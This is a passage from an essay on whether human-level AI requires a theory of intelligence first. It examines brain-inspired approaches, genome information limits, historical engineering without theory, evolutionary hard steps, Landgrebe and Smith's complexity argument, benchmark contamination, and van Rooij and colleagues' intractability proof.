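Other researchers think the missing knowledge is in the brain. Brains are the only general intelligences we know of, they argue, so an engineer who ignores them discards the best available evidence. Anthony Zador and many colleagues made this case in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed that engineers should first build machines that match animals at dealing with the physical world. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Brains evolved mostly for tasks of this kind, and language came very late.

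History gives them some support. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognising network on the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex, and his design is an ancestor of the networks that later transformed computer vision. But computer science has also helped neuroscience. Computer scientists had the reward-learning algorithm before neuroscientists recognised it in dopamine cells. And backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, came from a mathematical insight about how to work out each connection's contribution to an error, not from a discovery in the brain.

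Neuroscience has given engineers useful hints. To show that it is a prerequisite, its advocates would have to name something that engineers need and can learn only from the brain. Their best candidate is probably skill in the physical world, but robot makers who don't know how the brain produces that skill can still test one design after another.

### How much design is in the genome?

Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine, arguing mainly that the problem was smaller than Allen thought. He took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and he answered that this is impossible because the genome can't hold enough information to specify them all.

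The calculation starts with roughly 3.2 billion letters of DNA. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the total is about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and a compressed version would be far smaller. Kurzweil put it at about 50 million bytes in a passage that Steven Novella quotes in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), and at only 23 million in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, so the figure is rough. The brain, meanwhile, has something like 100 trillion connections between 100 billion neurons. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of where each connection goes would need

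10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about nine million times more than 50 million bytes, so the genome can't contain the list. It must contain rules for growing a brain, which cells apply repeatedly, with much randomness at first and self-organisation afterwards. Experience then adds much more information, as Kurzweil accepts, but an AI system can learn from experience too.

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers rejects the inference from a small genome to a simple brain, and complains that Kurzweil never says how anyone will reverse-engineer the brain. Myers foresees "a long hard slog" through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. Novella points out that the two men do agree that nobody can read the brain's design off the genome, so someone has to study the brain itself.

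A genome can be short because it leaves so much out. A gene gives the order of the building blocks in a protein, but physics folds the protein into shape, the growing embryo supplies the chemistry, and the womb supplies the conditions. An engineer who wanted to simulate this process on a computer would have to provide all of that separately, just as a compressed file needs a program to unpack it. A short design can also be very hard to find, as E = mc² was. There are 2 to the power of 400 million different files of 50 million bytes, and almost all of them are junk.

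Deutsch uses a similar argument in the Oxford Martin School essay. People can create explanations and, he believes, apes can't, so this ability must come from the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that we might be just one idea away from AGI. But those genetic differences turn an ape's brain into a human one, and someone starting without an ape's brain may need many more ideas.

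Kurzweil's number is a fair answer to the claim that engineers must specify each circuit by hand. It doesn't show that they can do without understanding, and Kurzweil didn't say it did. He wanted researchers to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use the brain's methods. His passing remark that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions" is a stronger objection to Allen's premise.

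### Engines, sheep and aeroplanes

Engineers and farmers have often made things work before anyone could explain why they worked, but they usually knew something relevant. The useful comparison is between what they knew and what they didn't.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the near-vacuum. Natural philosophers had known since the 1640s that air has weight, and the engine relied on that. Nobody knew that heat was a form of energy, and for the next century many scientists thought it was a fluid. Sadi Carnot still treated it as one in 1824, when he worked out that there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from heat. In its modern form, the limit is

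maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) give a limit of about 16%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put the theory on a sound footing only around 1850.

By then, engines did several times as much work with the same fuel. John Smeaton had improved Newcomen's design by changing one part of a model at a time and measuring the result. James Watt had noticed that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water, so he added a separate condenser to keep the cylinder hot. This counts against Hsu's view that steady improvement requires deep comprehension. Theory did help later, when engineers learned from it how much more efficient engines could become and that hotter steam was the way to achieve this.

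Livestock breeders knew even less about causes. In the second half of the eighteenth century, Robert Bakewell of Leicestershire bred a new type of sheep that fattened unusually fast. He knew that lambs take after their parents, and that mating close relatives makes a type more uniform. He also hired out his rams, so he could compare their offspring in different flocks. He didn't know what parents pass on. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and scientists mostly ignored them until 1900. In the meantime, many breeders falsely believed that a mare's first mate could affect her later foals by other stallions.

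Selection works anyway. In modern terms, the gain per generation is

R = h² × S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average and h² is the share of the variation that they pass on. If the chosen sheep are 10 kg heavier than average and h² is 0.3, their lambs will be about 3 kg heavier. The breeder needs only a set of scales and some patience. But Bakewell began with sheep. Breeding shows that people can improve a complex system without understanding it, and says much less about making one in the first place.

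The Wright brothers did make something new, and they are the closest of the three to what an AI engineer would have to do. They worked from a formula for the lift on a wing:

lift = k × area × speed² × C

C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant that engineers had traditionally set at 0.005 for lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel that autumn from a wooden box, made balances from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, and tested some 200 miniature wings. From their glider measurements they also concluded that k was nearer 0.0033. For 510 square feet of wing, a speed of 30 miles an hour and a C of 0.5, the formula gives nearly 1,150 pounds of lift with the old constant and about 760 with the new one, which is roughly the weight of their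 1903 aeroplane and its pilot.

The Wright brothers understood a lot about flying, especially how a pilot could keep control. They had a good predictive model and an inexpensive way to test designs, but they did not know why a curved wing produces the lift it does. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were only then working out the mathematics, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of real, finite wings came at the end of the First World War.

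Trial and error works only when inventors can recognise partial success. Newcomen's successors could tell a better engine from a worse one by how much coal it burned, and the Wrights could read the lift off a dial. The atomic bomb could not have been invented this way, because a piece of uranium slightly too small to explode looks like any other piece of metal. Only someone with the theory would know that a larger piece was worth trying.

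Much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether intelligence can be reached by improving partly working versions. Roitblat suspects that the necessary discoveries may have no such versions, so that progress will be invisible until it is nearly complete. Deutsch goes further and argues that apes copy useful behaviour without understanding its purpose, so that even they have none of the ability that matters. If they are right, AGI is more like the atomic bomb, which needed a theory first. The best evidence against them is that evolution produced human intelligence without a theory.

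### What evolution managed without understanding

Natural selection produced human brains just by copying whatever happened to reproduce. This refutes the claim that intelligence can come only from a theory of intelligence. It also creates a difficulty for Deutsch, who told Naval that evolution can improve things only by small changes, each of which has to result in a living organism, while a person can leap straight to a new kind of aeroplane. But Deutsch also believes that the ability to make such leaps evolved, which means that small, unplanned steps were enough to produce it.

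Defenders of the premise can argue that people need a theory even if nature didn't, because engineers don't have the billions of years and the planet that evolution had. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue instead that engineers can probably do fairly soon what blind evolution could do. Moravec compares AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate this reasoning into two arguments. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. The other is that evolution's success shows the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will find some way of solving it.

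Rerunning evolution would be staggeringly expensive. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, since testing an artificial creature means simulating its brain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each of them a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons makes 10²⁴, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. They then suppose that a computer has to get through a billion years of this in one year:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (operations per second to simulate one neuron)

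The last number could be as low as 1 for a very coarse model, or around 10¹⁰ for a very detailed one. Shulman and Bostrom give the total as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would raise this to only about 10³¹.

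An engineer could evolve intelligence with less computation than it would take to replay natural evolution. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep arising. A breeder of programs could skip all that and select for reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. The amount of computation required therefore gives some support to the practical version of the premise. People need some knowledge to guide the search, as the Wrights had when they tested wings, though they may not need a full theory.

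The argument from difficulty doesn't need these calculations, but it is subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone around to observe them. If intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, we should expect to find that it evolved on ours. But even if it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, whoever asks the question will be living on a planet where it evolved. If both hypotheses predict this observation equally well, it can't favour either of them.

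Whether they predict it equally well depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms and don't yet know its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes far more likely, because everyone would be in those rooms on heads and only 1% on tails:

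P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that more people exist. You therefore start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

The self-indication assumption makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. This would rescue the argument, but it would also outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the assumption. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

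Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that our existence didn't require, such as other clever animals. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. We could have existed without any of these animals, so their abilities are probably not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. This argument has two weaknesses. Octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human thought, as chess programs do. And all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the unlikely step could have happened before the lineages split.

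The other source is timing. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. If a planet has to get through *n* hard steps in order, the chance of finishing by time *t* grows roughly as *tⁿ*. The Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion are left, so among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed as early as ours did is

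(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ

The probability is an unremarkable 21% for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred, so we probably didn't get here through hundreds of separate lucky steps.

In the same model, the hard steps are spread over the planet's history, typically hundreds of millions of years apart, so two of them are very unlikely to have fallen within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If that is right, and if what is hard for evolution is also hard for engineers, most of the difficulty in building a human-level machine is in reaching the level of an ape. Deutsch could still be right that getting from there to human level needs one very good idea, since the model allows one hard step in that period, but natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone having the idea first.

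## Is the brain too complex for any mathematical model?

Evolution had no model of the brains it produced, but engineers who work with computers may need one. Allen and Deutsch thought that the necessary theory was missing and that researchers might one day find it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that nobody will ever have the mathematical model that a human-level machine would need. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

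1. An AGI must be at least about as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

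"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A clock is complicated, but its parts stay the same and a few equations predict its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith call such a system a logic system. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) summarises the seven features they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts, the parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act on them together. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps moving. It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases can mislead about any one of them. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Simon is less sure that the brain is complex in this sense, because how much chaos a healthy brain contains is debatable.

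Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, not merely beyond today's technology. They also think engineers will never match the general intelligence of a crow. In their view, new mathematics could make AGI possible only if it were a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled that out. They keep the core argument in the second edition (2025) and add a chapter on the status of physics.

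Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for the brain's dynamics. As materialists, they accept that the brain obeys physical laws, and they don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

### Ergodicity and the shrinking gambler

If 6,000 people each roll a die once, their average will be close to 3.5. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get nearly the same average. Rolling a die is therefore an ergodic process, one in which the average over one long history matches the average over all possible histories. In symbols,

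(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

where X(t) is the quantity at time t, the left side is its average over one history of length T, and E[X] is its average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

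If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 50p. A few very lucky people hold nearly all the money, and only about one player in seven has made a profit.

Machine learning also relies on an average. A developer adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is small:

average training error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) / n

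The developer then hopes that the average error on future cases will also be small. Statistical theory supports this hope if the training examples and the future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to appear in one as in the other. If the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, a low training error no longer guarantees a low error on future cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, distribution shift is unavoidable and no sample of past human behaviour can be adequate.

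This step doesn't follow, because a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. The players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes, so a model that learned the odds from the first thousand rounds would still be right about the next thousand if it tracked the right quantity. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, point out that when wealth multiplies in this way, the changes in its logarithm are ergodic. Each round adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm of a player's wealth. The average change is −0.053, which corresponds to the 5% loss, whether we follow one player for a long time or a crowd for one round.

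Landgrebe and Smith warn that the game doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns a model needs. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they give the climate and the brain as examples of systems too irregular for any model to capture fully. So their argument depends less on ergodicity than on the claim that human behaviour has too few lasting patterns to learn from.

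The number of possible new situations doesn't show that the brain is too complex to model. If a conversation allows 1,000 sensible replies at each turn, ten turns allow 10³⁰ different conversations, and no training set could contain them all. But anyone who has learned to carry can add two 20-digit numbers that nobody has added before. Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on, and choices in tasks that researchers had altered, so some patterns in human behaviour do carry over to new cases. Experiments are needed to find out how far current systems can cope with real novelty.

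### Two replies from theory

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues published in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a bounded range of inputs that includes its endpoints, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. The theorem guarantees that some neural network g with a single hidden layer satisfies

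|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range

Roughly, each hidden unit can add a step up or down, and enough small steps will follow any curve. If the slope of a curve never exceeds 1, then 50 steps between 0 and 1 can stay within 0.01 of it. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and that training on limited data might never find it. They are right, and the network might also be impractically large. With ten inputs instead of one, the same crude construction would need 50¹⁰ pieces, or about 10¹⁷.

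They also object that the theorem needs a fixed function, whereas a complex system's behaviour keeps changing. This is less convincing. A person who answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday may be responding to what happened in between, and a fixed function can account for that if its input includes those events. Language models already work this way, and can answer the same question differently depending on the conversation before it.

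Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible depends on what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes according to

state at time t = e^(−iHt/ħ) × state at the start

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of everything in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature.

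Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and is no help without H and the starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ particles and the surroundings that exchange energy and information with it. Nobody has such a description or can make the measurements it would require.

That is a good answer to anyone who treats the principle as a plan for building AGI, but it makes Landgrebe and Smith's own thesis harder to describe as mathematical. If the obstacle is that nobody can obtain the equations and the measurements, then it is a limit on what people can find out. They write in the 2026 paper that they don't think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. This claim is close to the argument from limited minds, and it needs evidence about human minds.

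### What the benchmarks can show

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 paper explaining why they distrust benchmark scores. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, and many people take rising scores on them as evidence that AGI is getting closer. When researchers hid wrong answer options from a multiple-choice test, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which suggests that the test was in their training data. Some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Language models that grade other models' work tend to rate longer answers higher.

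Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. By early 2026 the best models could solve about 80% of them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains why it stopped reporting scores on the test. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem's description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of one problem, recited details of the official solution, including the line numbers.

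Bad tests make models look worse than they are, while leaked answers make them look better. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, and amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the full set. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score at most 84%.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and harder problems, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of those problems were also broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, so 80.3% is not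 a reliable measure of ability either.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis. Such benchmarks aren't evidence for or against it, so the case against AGI has to rest on the argument about models.

### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks the argument goes wrong at step 2. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. He argues that AGI requires only the same results, so engineers can do without a model of the brain. The machine doesn't have to match any particular person either, because people's abilities vary and it would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport compares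 Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, and who overlooks rockets.

Rapaport also thinks they set the standard too high. They ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, even though human drivers have accidents. They have since denied demanding perfection, arguing that nobody knows how to emulate a mind at any level of exactness. That claim is hard to reconcile with their 2026 paper, which describes language models as partial models of a complex system.

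A partial model can be more useful than a complete one. A hot-air balloon pilot could in principle apply the laws of mechanics to every atom of gas in the balloon, but would do much better to watch the gas's temperature. Rapaport argues that all thinking, including human thinking, has to leave things out in this way, because a mind that considered everything would never act.

Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this theorem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. He thinks they show at most that nobody can model the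 brain with today's mathematics, and that they rely on the authority of Feynman and Heisenberg to claim that no mathematics ever could. Other critics of AGI have since tried to supply a proof, about the difficulty of learning human-like behaviour from data.

The definition of "complex" makes the gap harder to see. As Rapaport notes, Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict reliably. On that definition, step 4 is true by definition, but step 5, that the brain is a complex system, assumes most of what they set out to prove. If they instead define complexity by the seven features, step 5 is plausible, but they have to show that no system with those features allows a good enough model. Simon doubts that they can show this for every case, since engineers often find a good enough approximation when they need one. For instance,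 no exact formula covers the motion of three bodies under gravity, but NASA could approximate such motion well enough to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft.

In a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI, but he has two reservations. First, "never" is a very long time, and someone may discover the mathematics that mental processes require. Second, he questions step 3 because people can build systems that they can't model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs.

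The Game of Life, which Simon mentions, illustrates the same point with very simple rules. Every square on a grid is live or dead. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three comes to life, and every other square is dead in the next round. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet a beginner can program the game in an afternoon. Landgrebe and Smith would call it a logic system because a computer runs it by fixed rules. So a logic system isn't necessarily predictable, and they can't assume that its behaviour is too limited for intelligence.

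An anonymous reviewer of the book for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) draws a different conclusion from the same facts. The reviewer argues that if people can build complex systems they don't understand, AGI may be possible, but complexity rules out a formal guarantee that it will be safe.

### How do brains cope with novelty?

People usually cope with the complex systems they live among. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They therefore need to explain how a physical brain does what they think no computer can.

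Simon argues that if coping with a complex environment requires an adequate model of it, and nobody can have such a model, then people don't cope either. But if people cope with rough and often mistaken models, a machine might too. He also doubts that individuals cope very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and suggests that computer models are our best tools for coping with hurricanes.

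The argument from distribution shift raises a similar problem. Natural selection shaped the brain in environments that no longer exist, and everything a person has learned comes from past events. If no sample of the past could prepare a system for an open-ended future, then evolution and childhood couldn't have prepared us. Since they evidently did, the past must contain patterns that still hold, or some ways of learning must handle change well. Either way, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why machines can't benefit from them too.

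Their best available reason is that a brain is itself a complex system and responds to the world directly, without running a model, whereas a computer can only execute a model that someone has obtained. This avoids the dilemma, but the argument then depends on the claim that only complex systems can be intelligent. Simon replies that engineers want to reproduce human-level intelligence, and it isn't obvious that this requires human-level complexity. He adds that neural networks have several of the seven features during training. For instance, their parameters change, and two training runs can get stuck in different places.

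Simon also distinguishes copying one system from making another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may be a serious obstacle for someone who wants a digital copy of their own brain, but an engineer who wants AGI only has to build a new intelligent system.

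### The weather as a test

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine could at best partially emulate the human mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is useful because the weather is a good example of a complex system and anyone can check how accurate the forecasts are.

Chaos does limit them. As a rough model, suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days:

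error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

If the starting error is 1% of the normal variation in the weather, it grows to 8% after six days and 64% after twelve, by which time the forecast is nearly worthless. Better instruments help little, because halving the starting error gains only two more days. Gaining twenty days would require making the error about a thousand times smaller. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that approximate models of such systems drift away from reality exponentially.

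But forecasters take new measurements and start again several times a day, so the error doesn't keep growing for twelve days, and the forecast for the next few days stays useful. People deal with one another in much the same way. A teacher can't predict an hour in advance how a lesson will go, but can watch the pupils' faces and adjust. A machine that keeps receiving new information can also make corrections, so it doesn't need a model that stays accurate forever.

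Forecasters have also improved their predictions by using AI models that learn from past weather, a method Landgrebe and Smith consider unreliable for complex systems. A traditional forecasting model solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI model instead learns from decades of records how one day's weather tends to lead to the next. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted storm paths better than the leading traditional models did.

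This success refutes any general claim that models trained on the past must fail on complex systems, but it is weaker evidence about minds. Every hurricane obeys the same physics, while people invent new words, laws and technologies, and may change their behaviour because of a prediction about it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that human life changes faster than the weather. To reach their conclusion, they would also have to show that it changes too fast for any machine that keeps learning and correcting itself, yet slowly enough for people to keep up.

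## Has learning human-like behaviour from data been proved infeasible?

A program with human abilities might exist and still be impossible to find. Landgrebe and Smith made this claim about neural networks but, as Rapaport complained, they had no proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive and computer scientists, claim to prove that creating a machine that behaves like a person is "intrinsically computationally intractable", even with perfect data and any learning method that anyone may ever invent. They grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so they accept that a suitable program exists.

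If the proof is correct, it answers the main objection to the argument from the missing theory, which is that engineers who can't write the program could find it by search or training.

### Hard in the worst case

A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows so fast with their size that no computer could solve the large ones. Suppose a host has to choose which of 100 people to invite, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". Checking one guest list is quick, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. A computer that checked a billion billion lists a second would take about a thousandth of a second to check every list for 50 people, but about 40,000 years for 100 people.

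Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Nobody has found a method that is fast for every set of conditions. "Fast" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this fast, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution this fast. SAT is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

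NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. If every condition mentions only two people, the host can quickly work out whether all the conditions can be met, even with thousands of guests, by following chains of consequences. For example, "Ann or Bob" means that leaving out Ann forces the host to invite Bob, which may force another choice. Chip designers routinely solve SAT problems with huge numbers of variables, because real circuits have patterns that a program can exploit.

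A hardness result matters in practice only if the cases people need to solve are among the hard ones. Cryptographers depend on problems that are hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances already bring most of the benefits of P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain secure.

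### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b*. Ingenia must use the examples to find a program *A*, of length at most *K*, that acts like a human slightly more often than random guessing would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning. In symbols, Ingenia's method must, with probability at least δ(n), produce a program for which

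Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a new situation drawn from the same distribution, D, as the examples. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that people might show in situation *s*, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. The margin over chance, ε(n), and the method's own success rate, δ(n), can both be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d* as *n* grows.

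Say there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show 16 of them. A random guess succeeds 1.56% of the time. If *n* is 100 and both margins are 1/n², Ingenia's program has to succeed at least 1.57% of the time, and the method may fail to produce such a program in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000.

Ingenia's data also contain no errors, and a good enough program is guaranteed to exist. Real engineers train on messy text from the internet, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. They prove that Ingenia's task is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

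### The reduction

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver gets samples of *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of the following is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* gets every label right.
2. No program of length at most *k* is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

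With *n* at 100 and *c* at 0.1, the margin in the second case is about one in ten quintillion, so every short program is practically useless. The solver has to determine which case holds. This can be hard, even though perfect and useless programs are so far apart, because a perfect program may be hidden among about 2ᵏ candidates.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

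1. Treat the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run Ingenia's method to get a program.
3. Test the program on new samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times, because the method is allowed to fail often, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

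If a successful program beats chance by one percentage point, it will get about 51,000 out of 100,000 new samples right. A useless one will get about 50,000, and luck will rarely move either count by more than 500. Each step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, Ingenia's method can't exist.

### Decoys, and a different use for AI

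Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", impressive but wrong in exponentially many situations. They think a system that seems very human-like has not been tested critically enough. They draw the same conclusion about single abilities, such as language and reasoning, because each covers an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the abilities one by one would not help, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole, and they argue that no such way exists.

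Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns psychologists about several traps. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's news item about the article, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

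Van Rooij and colleagues more broadly want to recover an older use of AI, as a source of tools for theories of the mind. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that people can build a mind and that doing so would be enough to explain it. Some makeists add that building a mind is necessary for explaining it, which is close to Dileep George's view. Van Rooij and colleagues want psychologists to state theories as precise computational problems and then check whether a brain could solve them. For instance, a theory that people always find the shortest route round any number of errands would require the brain to solve an NP-hard problem, so the theory probably needs revising. This is good advice whether or not the Ingenia Theorem applies to people, but NP-hardness is again about worst cases, and a brain may only have to handle the errands that people actually run.

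### One letter for two distributions

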